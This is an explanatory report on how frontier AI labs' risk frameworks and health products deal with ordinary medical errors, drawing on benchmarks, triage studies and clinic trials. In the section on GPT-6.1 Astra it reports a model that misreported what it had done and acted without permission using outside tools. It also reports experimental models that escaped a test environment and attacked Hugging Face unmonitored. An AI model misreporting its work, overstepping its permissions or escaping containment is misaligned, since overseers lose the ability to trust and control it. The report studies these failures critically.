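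SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion probably covers much medical advice, though it might not cover a false statement that first appeared in a model's output.

OpenAI's definitions are looser than the statute in some respects. The definition in its Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk of more than 50 deaths from a single incident and does not itself require any particular conduct, so its wording could cover an update that killed 60 people. But OpenAI also lists the four categories of risk that the definition currently addresses, and an honest medical mistake fits none of them. The company could add a category without changing the definition.

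The Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold but does not require a single incident, so separate errors could meet it if they killed thousands of people over several years. But OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk also meets five criteria: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Fatal medical errors are plainly plausible. They are also measurable, probably more so than most of the risks OpenAI does track, and they would be severe if there were enough of them.

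The last two criteria are harder to meet. "Net new" means that the outcome could not have happened in the same way, or on the same scale, with the tools of 2021. People gave bad medical advice long before then, but no single adviser in 2021 was answering health questions from hundreds of millions of people a week. "Instantaneous or irremediable" means that people feel the harm at once or nobody can feasibly put it right. Deaths from medical errors would build up gradually, and OpenAI could correct the model along the way. No individual death can be remedied, but the criterion seems to concern the outcome as a whole, so medical errors would probably not meet it.

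### Why the labs keep the list short

Labs have good reasons to treat extreme harms separately. A lab that discovers a dangerous answer about chest pain can correct it and protect later patients, but it may have no such chance after someone releases an engineered virus. Safety engineers ordinarily learn a great deal from accidents and near misses, and OpenAI points out that a company may need strong safeguards against new kinds of severe harm before they have ever happened.

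Another reason is that other institutions already deal with medicine, so it would make little sense for a lab's weapons experts to duplicate the FDA's work. Medicine had device regulators, hospitals and professional bodies with decades of experience, while no established regulator checked whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a weapon.

But this division of labour works only if the medical institutions cover what the labs leave out, and those institutions may not cover the person at home who asks a general chatbot about chest pain.

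The labs also want decision-makers to focus on the worst risks. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Both companies say they handle less extreme harms through other policies and safety work. A committee that had to review hundreds of hazards before every release might well spend too little time on the worst ones. That is a good argument for listing less extreme harms separately, but it does not show that they can be managed without thresholds, tests and someone who can stop a release.

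Legislators can apparently also get a risk onto a lab's list before the lab has a good test for it. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the criteria. About a year later, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework included harmful manipulation, which covers much of the same ground. OpenAI probably included it because it is named in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory, has set no detailed tiers for it, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

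### GPT-6.1 Astra

Safety tests can stop a release even though no outsider has to approve it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal).

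This decision had a significant downside, since the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. In November OpenAI said that it had held back several models, including this one, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases.

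A capability threshold does not seem to have been the deciding factor. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That rating calls for stronger safeguards but does not rule out a release, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November with the same rating. Jain's reasons concerned GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour rather than its capabilities. Behaviour matters under the Preparedness Framework mainly as part of the case for safeguards, because a model that could do great damage has to be reliable enough not to do it.

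Both faults could also hurt patients. A doctor might rely on an assistant that falsely reports that it checked for drug interactions. Work on catastrophic risk can therefore make a model safer for medicine as a side effect. But Jain did not mention health answers, and neither of OpenAI's frameworks would have required the company to hold the model back even if the model had missed twice as many heart attacks as its predecessor.

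OpenAI's process had failed two months earlier, in July, on a risk well within its scope, when experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it will sometimes act on bad test results, but a company can only act on dangers it has looked for and measured properly.

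### Objections from safety engineering

Some labs now describe their reasoning as a safety case, as makers of NHS software do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the shelving, calls such cases an aspiration. OpenAI acknowledges it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models grow more complex in new ways as they become more capable.

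Safety engineers object that frontier safety cases identify hazards inconsistently. In established practice, engineers search systematically for what could go wrong with a system in the setting where people will use it, and their safety case must address each hazard they find. A frontier developer may instead start from one dangerous ability, then argue that the model lacks it or that safeguards contain it. Even if that argument is sound, the developer doesn't have to address hazards that nobody identified.

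The lists in the table partly support this objection. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic has no separate one among its four. OpenAI covers manipulation in only one of its two documents. Some of these differences may reflect real differences of judgement, and Anthropic may well deal with cyberattacks under other policies. But the companies sell very similar products, so one would expect systematic searches for hazards to produce more similar lists.

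A lab does not have to search for hazards everywhere with equal effort. It could start with the most common uses of its model, which include health questions. This is a response to the objection a lab could raise, that a search for every hazard of a general-purpose model would never end. Asking device makers to "walk backward" has the same difficulty.

The frameworks also do poorly by the standards of other industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost no companies stated in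 numbers how much risk they would tolerate, and few searched systematically for unknown risks.

The scores depend on the researchers' choice of criteria and on what companies wrote down, so a careful lab with a brief document would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. But the criticism about risk tolerance still applies to both companies. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic commits to explaining whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Neither says what probability of catastrophe it would refuse to accept, whereas a device maker must set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance. A numerical limit is much harder to set for something that has never happened, though, than for missed heart attacks, which a lab could count in test conversations.

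## How do labs handle ordinary medical errors?

Frontier labs deal with ordinary medical errors mainly through usage policies, training and product tests, all outside their catastrophic-risk frameworks. OpenAI, for instance, has had doctors review more than 700,000 example answers to health questions. The usage policies mostly set rules for customers and put few duties on the lab.

### Rules for customers

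OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from offering other people an AI tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. They also forbid automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. Neither rule prohibits people from asking ChatGPT about their own chest pain.

The earlier wording was less clear. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes its ban on the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", with medical advice as an example. Rumours spread online in 2025 that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, but its behaviour stayed the same, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

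Anthropic's *Usage Policy* classes a recommendation as high-risk if it diagnoses a condition, changes a treatment or dose, or interprets someone's symptoms to judge how urgently they need care. A qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and the recipient must know that AI produced it. General information and explanations of a diagnosis that a doctor has already given are exempt. If a model controls equipment that gives a drug, the equipment must enforce the dose limit independently of the model. UpDoc similarly keeps its dose calculator separate from the conversation.

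Under these rules, if the hypothetical symptom app Heart Helper were built on Claude, a clinician would have to review each assessment before the user saw it. At one minute per review, a million conversations a month would take about 16,700 hours, the work of roughly 100 full-time clinicians. But the rule applies to users who provide recommendations, and nobody fits that description when a person at home asks Claude directly. The policy doesn't mention this case, and as worded it seems to let Claude give that person the same assessment without a reviewer.

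### ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare

Both companies launched health products in January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space within ChatGPT for a small group of early users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Users could connect wellness apps and, in the US, their medical records. OpenAI promised that health information and memories from this space would never carry over to other chats.

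OpenAI ended that separation in July, when it opened the product to American adults and let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation. It did so because more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, conversations that use the records can now also create memories for later chats. In July ChatGPT asked permission by default before using the records, but for new connections since September the default has been to "allow low-risk actions". The company still does not train its foundation models on the connected data or use it to target advertisements.

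Access to medical records could prevent some errors, for instance if the assistant sees that a user with chest pain takes a blood thinner. It could also cause errors when the records are out of date. OpenAI warns that a record may still list a medication the patient has stopped taking.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that the company does not intend any of its services for diagnosing or treating health conditions. This covers both the consumer product and ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version it sells to hospitals. The terms also tell hospital users not to rely primarily on ChatGPT's output and not to use it to analyse medical images or ECG waveforms. These two restrictions closely follow the FDA's criteria for decision-support software that is not regulated as a medical device.

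OpenAI's consumer product does not include a business associate agreement, the American health privacy contract, so hospitals have to buy a professional version. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* required these customers to test accuracy for their own uses and disclaimed liability for any diagnosis or treatment a patient received. It capped OpenAI's total liability under the addendum at $1 million or three times the customer's annual payments, whichever was greater. A clinic paying $100,000 a year could therefore recover at most $1 million, however many patients were involved.

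Claude for Healthcare is mainly for hospitals, insurers and health technology companies. In Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency at health systems*, an Anthropic executive described it as a set of connectors, "not new models or even new products". The connectors give Claude access to sources such as American insurance coverage rules and diagnosis codes, and one suggested use is to propose whether an insurer should approve a treatment in advance. Under the current usage policy, a qualified person must review a refusal, but care that a clinician has ordered can be approved in full without review.

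At the same launch, Anthropic let paying American subscribers connect their health records to Claude. It designed Claude to add disclaimers, admit uncertainty and direct people to professionals. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, concludes that both companies' terms leave users to judge whether the health information is right.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

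OpenAI's main public measure of its models' health answers is HealthBench, which it released in May 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries to produce 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending in a message for the model to answer. Doctors wrote a separate checklist for every conversation, and the checklists contain 48,562 criteria, according to TechRound. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty for something a good answer would avoid. GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models, decides which criteria the answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

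A hypothetical checklist for chest pain shows how this can go wrong. Answer A is thoughtful but never mentions an ambulance, and answer B is a blunt instruction to call one.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Asks whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains the possible causes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
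| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 20 | 50% | 60% |

B could save the user's life but scores only ten percentage points more than A. Averaging over thousands of conversations hides such differences even more, so a score of 60% does not mean that 60% of the answers were safe.

Scores also depend heavily on the version of the test. In results that OpenAI published for seven older models, GPT-4o scored 32% on the full benchmark and 0% on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. The stronger o3 scored 59.8% and 31.6%. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that at least two doctors validated, all seven models scored between 82.6% and 92.8%.

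*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than the average. It also found that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. OpenAI says its 2026 models have improved at both.

The successor, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026 and tests work that doctors do. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* says it covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored doctors who had unlimited time and web access. By July every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released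 with the model on 3 September, also includes HealthBench results. OpenAI corrected them 19 days later because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

OpenAI ran another comparison for GPT-5.5 Instant, its default model for free users at the time. Doctors with internet access but no AI wrote replies to representative health conversations, and a separate panel rated 3,500 replies from the doctors and the models. The panel preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's replies on every criterion and found that they missed fewer warning signs than the doctors' replies. This is good evidence that the model writes better replies than doctors given the same text, but a doctor in a clinic would also examine the patient and could order a heart tracing.

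### What the score cannot show about patients

HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the model's task in HealthBench is to give the best possible response to the last message. The test ends before anyone decides whether to follow the advice. In the Heart Helper calculation, HealthBench could help estimate how often the app wrongly reassures someone with an emergency, but not how many of those people stay at home or how many come to harm. Even the first estimate would require separate results for emergencies. The version of the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* that anyone can run has an option to break scores down by theme, but it is off by default.

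The benchmark also uses prewritten conversations, so it cannot measure how often real users leave out details, such as that the pain began on the stairs.

OpenAI also monitors real conversations. It reported in June that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, it is hard to tell how good that is. If the rate had been 1%, it would now be 0.29%, or 2.9 million flagged responses per billion. A response can also be dangerous without containing a false statement. For example, "Chest pain is often muscular" is true, but it might persuade someone having a heart attack to delay getting help.

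### Self-harm and emotional distress

Labs test how models handle suicide and self-harm separately from ordinary medical errors, partly because a conversation about suicide can become dangerous without any factual mistake. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies both ban promoting suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic also classifies assessing or treating a mental health condition as high-risk medical advice.

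The GPT-6 Astra system card describes tests built from difficult real cases in which OpenAI's existing models did not yet respond ideally. In some of the self-harm conversations, no single message reveals what the user intends, so the model has to detect a pattern across messages and try to calm the situation. OpenAI reports that Astra did significantly better than earlier models. Six further sets of tests cover conversations with users under 18, on topics including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance on the assistant, and Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. OpenAI cautions that these scores do not show how often failures happen in ordinary use, because it chose the cases for their difficulty.

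According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, the company runs its mental health tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the models that way. Its tests for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, are designed to find the most a model can do.

### Could a poor health result stop a release?

Poor medical accuracy could probably stop a release at OpenAI, but no published rule says that it must. The system card explains that OpenAI runs its safety tests without the product's additional safeguards so that the model's own behaviour "meets our safety bar". Some of those tests cover self-harm, and a bad enough result might well delay a release. For the accuracy of medical answers, OpenAI's announcements in January, June and July describe a great deal of testing, including extensive work by doctors before Health in ChatGPT came out. They do not give a minimum score or name anyone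 who could stop a release over a low one. The company's leadership held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its honesty and its tendency to act without permission, and could presumably do the same with a model that missed heart attacks.

Anthropic limits its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophic risks and refers other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The usage policy governs what customers do with a model after release. Neither policy sets a threshold for medical errors that would block a release, or names who would make that decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make decisions under the scaling policy, but the policy does not prevent the company from holding a model back for other reasons. Google DeepMind's frontier framework has no threshold for medical errors either. The internal bodies that apply it might consider such errors, but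 the framework does not require them to.

### Compared with device risk management

OpenAI's policies, health announcements and system card contain many of the steps that ISO 14971 requires of a device maker.

| Step | OpenAI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Define the intended use | Partial | The terms exclude diagnosis and treatment, but the company trains models to recognise urgent symptoms |
| Identify hazards | Partial | Doctors look for ways answers fail, but the health announcements include no systematic list of hazards |
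| Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Absent | The company reports the quality of answers, not injuries |
| Set acceptable risk in advance | Absent | The health announcements give no limit |
| Reduce the risk | Present | Dedicated health training and safeguards for distressed users |
| Verify that the measures work | Partial | Benchmarks and doctors test the answers, but not what users do with them |
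| Check whether safeguards create new risks | Partial | The company tests for needless refusals and excessive caveats |
| Tell users about the remaining risk | Partial | It warns of mistakes without giving rates |
| Monitor after release | Partial | It tracks factual problems, but not what happens to patients |

The two missing steps, estimating the harm and setting a limit, matter most for a release decision. Without them, a company can show that a new model is better than the last one, but not that it is safe enough. Most of OpenAI's own comparisons show only this kind of improvement.

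Anthropic's usage policy is stricter than OpenAI's about expert review, at least for its customers' products. But the evidence Anthropic cited when it launched Claude for Healthcare was less relevant to a patient with chest pain than OpenAI's. Anthropic cited tests of medical calculations, of an AI agent's ability to complete medical tasks, and of honesty, but did not report how often Claude fails to recognise an emergency.

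### The argument from reach

OpenAI's best argument for working this way is the number of people it reaches. It released GPT-5.5 Instant to all free users in May, two months after the model it improved on, and by July it counted more than 300 million people a week asking health questions. An approved device would reach only the people who chose it, and its maker would generally need a new submission or an agreed change plan before replacing the model.

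If a general assistant handled 100 million symptom conversations a month, with the same error rates and user behaviour as Heart Helper without its safeguard, it would cause 2,000 serious harms a month. An update that cut wrong reassurance from 5% to 4% would prevent 400 of them, whereas Heart Helper's much stronger safeguard prevented 16. If device rules delayed the update by six months, 2,400 more serious harms would occur.

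The same arithmetic applies to a bad update. If wrong reassurance rose from 5% to 6%, the assistant would cause 400 more serious harms a month until somebody noticed, and a test of overall quality might not detect the change if the model had improved at everything else. The argument is a good reason not to put every update through slow approval, but a weak reason to release updates without a limit on dangerous errors. OpenAI already has doctors grading answers and software monitoring live conversations. It could use both to set a maximum rate of missed emergencies and hold back any update that exceeded it, without FDA approval.

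## What harm and benefit have been measured?

The Heart Helper calculation required estimates of how often an assistant wrongly reassures people with emergencies, how many of them follow its advice, and how many come to harm. Researchers have often measured how well models answer written cases, but they have much less evidence on what people do with the answers and very little on what happens to those people afterwards. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of health information that chatbots gave to patients. All 24 checked the accuracy of answers at one point in time, and 13 relied on small expert panels, typically of two to five people.

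### People using a chatbot, and the chatbot alone

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as models. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 British adults online and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

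The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the NHS's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
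|---|---:|---:|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model chose the right service about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. One reason is that users left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Participants then often failed to pick out the good suggestions, naming a relevant condition about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar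 words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% somewhat exaggerates the danger. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so a model that listed several had more chances than participants, who listed 1.33 on average. For someone with chest pain, choosing the right service matters more than naming the disease, and there the gap was about 12 percentage points. The models alone also chose the wrong service 44% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models did not help people decide where to go, but it does not show that they led to worse decisions than an ordinary web search would have.

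All three models are well out of date, and the participants were imagining symptoms instead of feeling them. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher test scores would not show that people now do better. Bean and colleagues found that models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Simulated patients also predicted participants' results poorly. Checking whether the problem has gone away would require repeating the experiment with people.

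### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York, began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they wrote 60 case descriptions and ran each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether someone close to them had commented on how serious the symptoms were. ChatGPT Health, which then ran on GPT-5 mini, had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

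For half of the descriptions, three physicians had judged that only one of these levels was right. Of the 64 answers about clear emergencies, 33 (52%) told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of the 128 answers about clearly non-urgent problems, 83 (65%) recommended more care than needed, usually a scheduled appointment and never the emergency department.

Over-referral occurred in 95% of the non-urgent answers when the description contained only symptoms and history, compared with 34% when it also included test results and examination findings. Most people at home have no laboratory results to type in, so the higher figure is probably closer to their situation.

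The 52% reported by Healthcare Brew (2026) and other outlets is based on only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma in 28 of 32 answers and the ketoacidosis in five of 32. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it missed no emergencies in 128 answers. That test did not include heart attacks. ChatGPT Health seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but had trouble with illnesses that become dangerous as they progress.

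In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family also raised the share of answers with changed advice from 3% to 13%. About half of all changes were towards less urgent care, and most of the changed answers were still in the range that the physicians considered acceptable. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but the sample was too small to rule out a clinically important one.

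The results on suicide are harder to dispute because they depend on whether a crisis-line banner appeared, not on how anyone grades an answer. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show this banner when a user may be at risk. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the description gave only symptoms. It appeared in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood results, which do not make a person thinking about an overdose any safer. Ten of the 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts never triggered the banner.

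### Does the 52% measure the model or the test?

According to DHInsights, OpenAI welcomed the research but objected that the test allowed only one message, whereas ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users add context by answering follow-up questions. The researchers replied that their descriptions were clearer than what real users write, so real conversations were unlikely to go better. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, also told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to healthcare is limited.

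In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined this dispute by giving the same 60 descriptions to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used the standard version of each description and changed only the wording and the form of the answer. The table gives the share of answers in which the models rated the asthma and ketoacidosis cases as less urgent than an emergency.

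| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies underestimated |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Much of the difference came from grading. In free text, the models typically told the patient with possible ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Two language models graded each answer by its main recommendation, so this advice often counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed two such answers rated both as safe, and did not agree that the asthma case had to be an emergency.

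The effect of the format was also inconsistent. In an earlier experiment by the same group, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 free-text answers, but in only four of 25 when it had to answer with a letter. The group first concluded that natural conversation improves the models' triage, but withdrew that general claim when the larger experiment suggested the opposite.

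The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. It depends on two illnesses, one of them disputed, and on a format few patients would use. But the critique doesn't show that the product was safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and when the six models were given only symptoms in the original format, they underestimated the asthma attack in eight of 12 answers.

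Conditional advice also depends heavily on the patient. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is sensible, but it works only if the patient has a meter, uses it and acts on the reading. Participants in the Bean experiment often overlooked good suggestions, so an answer that a physician rates as safe may still fail at home. A better test would let the model ask questions, answer them from a script, and then ask real people what they would do with the model's advice.

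### Newer models and human comparisons

Tests of more recent models report fewer missed emergencies, though on different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of respiratory questions, collected 50 answers from each model about high-risk situations. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in four, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. With only 50 answers, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate of underestimating urgency on such questions could plausibly be between 3% and 19%.

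Overall accuracy doesn't show how often a model misses an emergency. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time. Half of its 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50% without missing an emergency.

A study of children's heart tracings shows the same trade-off. For *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, Saraç, Paydaş and colleagues (2026) uploaded 264 tracings to the free versions of three chatbots in November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, failed to flag nine of the 22 urgent rhythm problems as significant. Gemini 3 flagged all 22, but also 76 of the 120 normal tracings. Parents could have missed an emergency by relying on ChatGPT, and would have had little reason to believe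 any particular alarm from Gemini.

People also make many mistakes without a chatbot. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about where to seek care. Laypeople were right 47% to 62% of the time, language models 58% to 76%, and symptom-checking apps 12% to 90%. The models' lead over laypeople is modest, and in the Bean experiment it did not carry over to the people who used them.

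Professionals are not a perfect standard either. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* found that ChatGPT 4o matched physicians' triage decisions in 76% of cases, while nurses matched them in 53% and Grok 3 in 47%. The study counted the physicians as right by definition, so it can't show who was right when nurses disagreed with them. Both models are now old.

There is a little evidence on what patients do after getting advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, covers triage tools, not general assistants. In one of the included studies, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have found care elsewhere, but a correct warning does not guarantee that the patient goes. The tools underestimated urgency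 in 2% to 17% of cases, and no study attributed a serious injury to them. That is mildly reassuring, although studies with a few hundred patients could easily miss a harm that affects one in 1,000.

Google has run a randomised study with real patients, but on a lower-risk task, preparing for appointments. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes users of the Google Health app who did this between November 2025 and May 2026. Some had an assistant designed for the task and others had a chatbot with minimal instructions. Because every group had an AI, the study can show which design works better but not whether patients benefit from having an AI at all.

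### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

The best evidence of benefit comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Penda built an assistant called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The version it introduced in 2025 reads the clinical officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it but can then ignore the advice.

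*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the AI assistant to about half of its clinical officers, chosen at random. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had it, reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, officers with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Per 100 visits, that is between five and six fewer with a diagnostic error and about seven fewer with a treatment error.

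Installing the software was not enough for this effect. In the first month, when officers often left red alerts unresolved, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda then coached its staff, appointed advocates for the assistant at each clinic and told officers how they compared with their colleagues. Visits also took longer with the assistant, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

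Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff helped to analyse the results and write the paper.

The reviewers also judged written notes without seeing the patients, so an assistant that prompts officers to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. The published figures imply that the reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the assistant, yet over 95% of the patients who answered said they felt better. Many of these errors, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic, probably do no harm that a patient would notice within eight days. An unnecessary antibiotic may still do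 harm later, or to other people, if it contributes to antibiotic resistance.

### The trial that counted patients

A later trial at Penda, involving some of the same researchers as the first study, measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

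Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the range was from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

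The trial left open whether the assistant helped patients. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which would have been a remarkable result for software that only comments on notes. The officers with the assistant again wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it leaves out the system's other costs.

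Six patients died during the trial and 27 were hospitalized, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the assistant. Reviewers also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 42 (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases, and the reviewers judged their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 716. This suggests that ignoring good advice was a bigger problem at these clinics than following bad advice.

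*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the assistant's previous version, which also ran on GPT-4o but which officers had to open themselves. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of these, officers carried at least part of the advice into their final notes. The assistant also reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 cases. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

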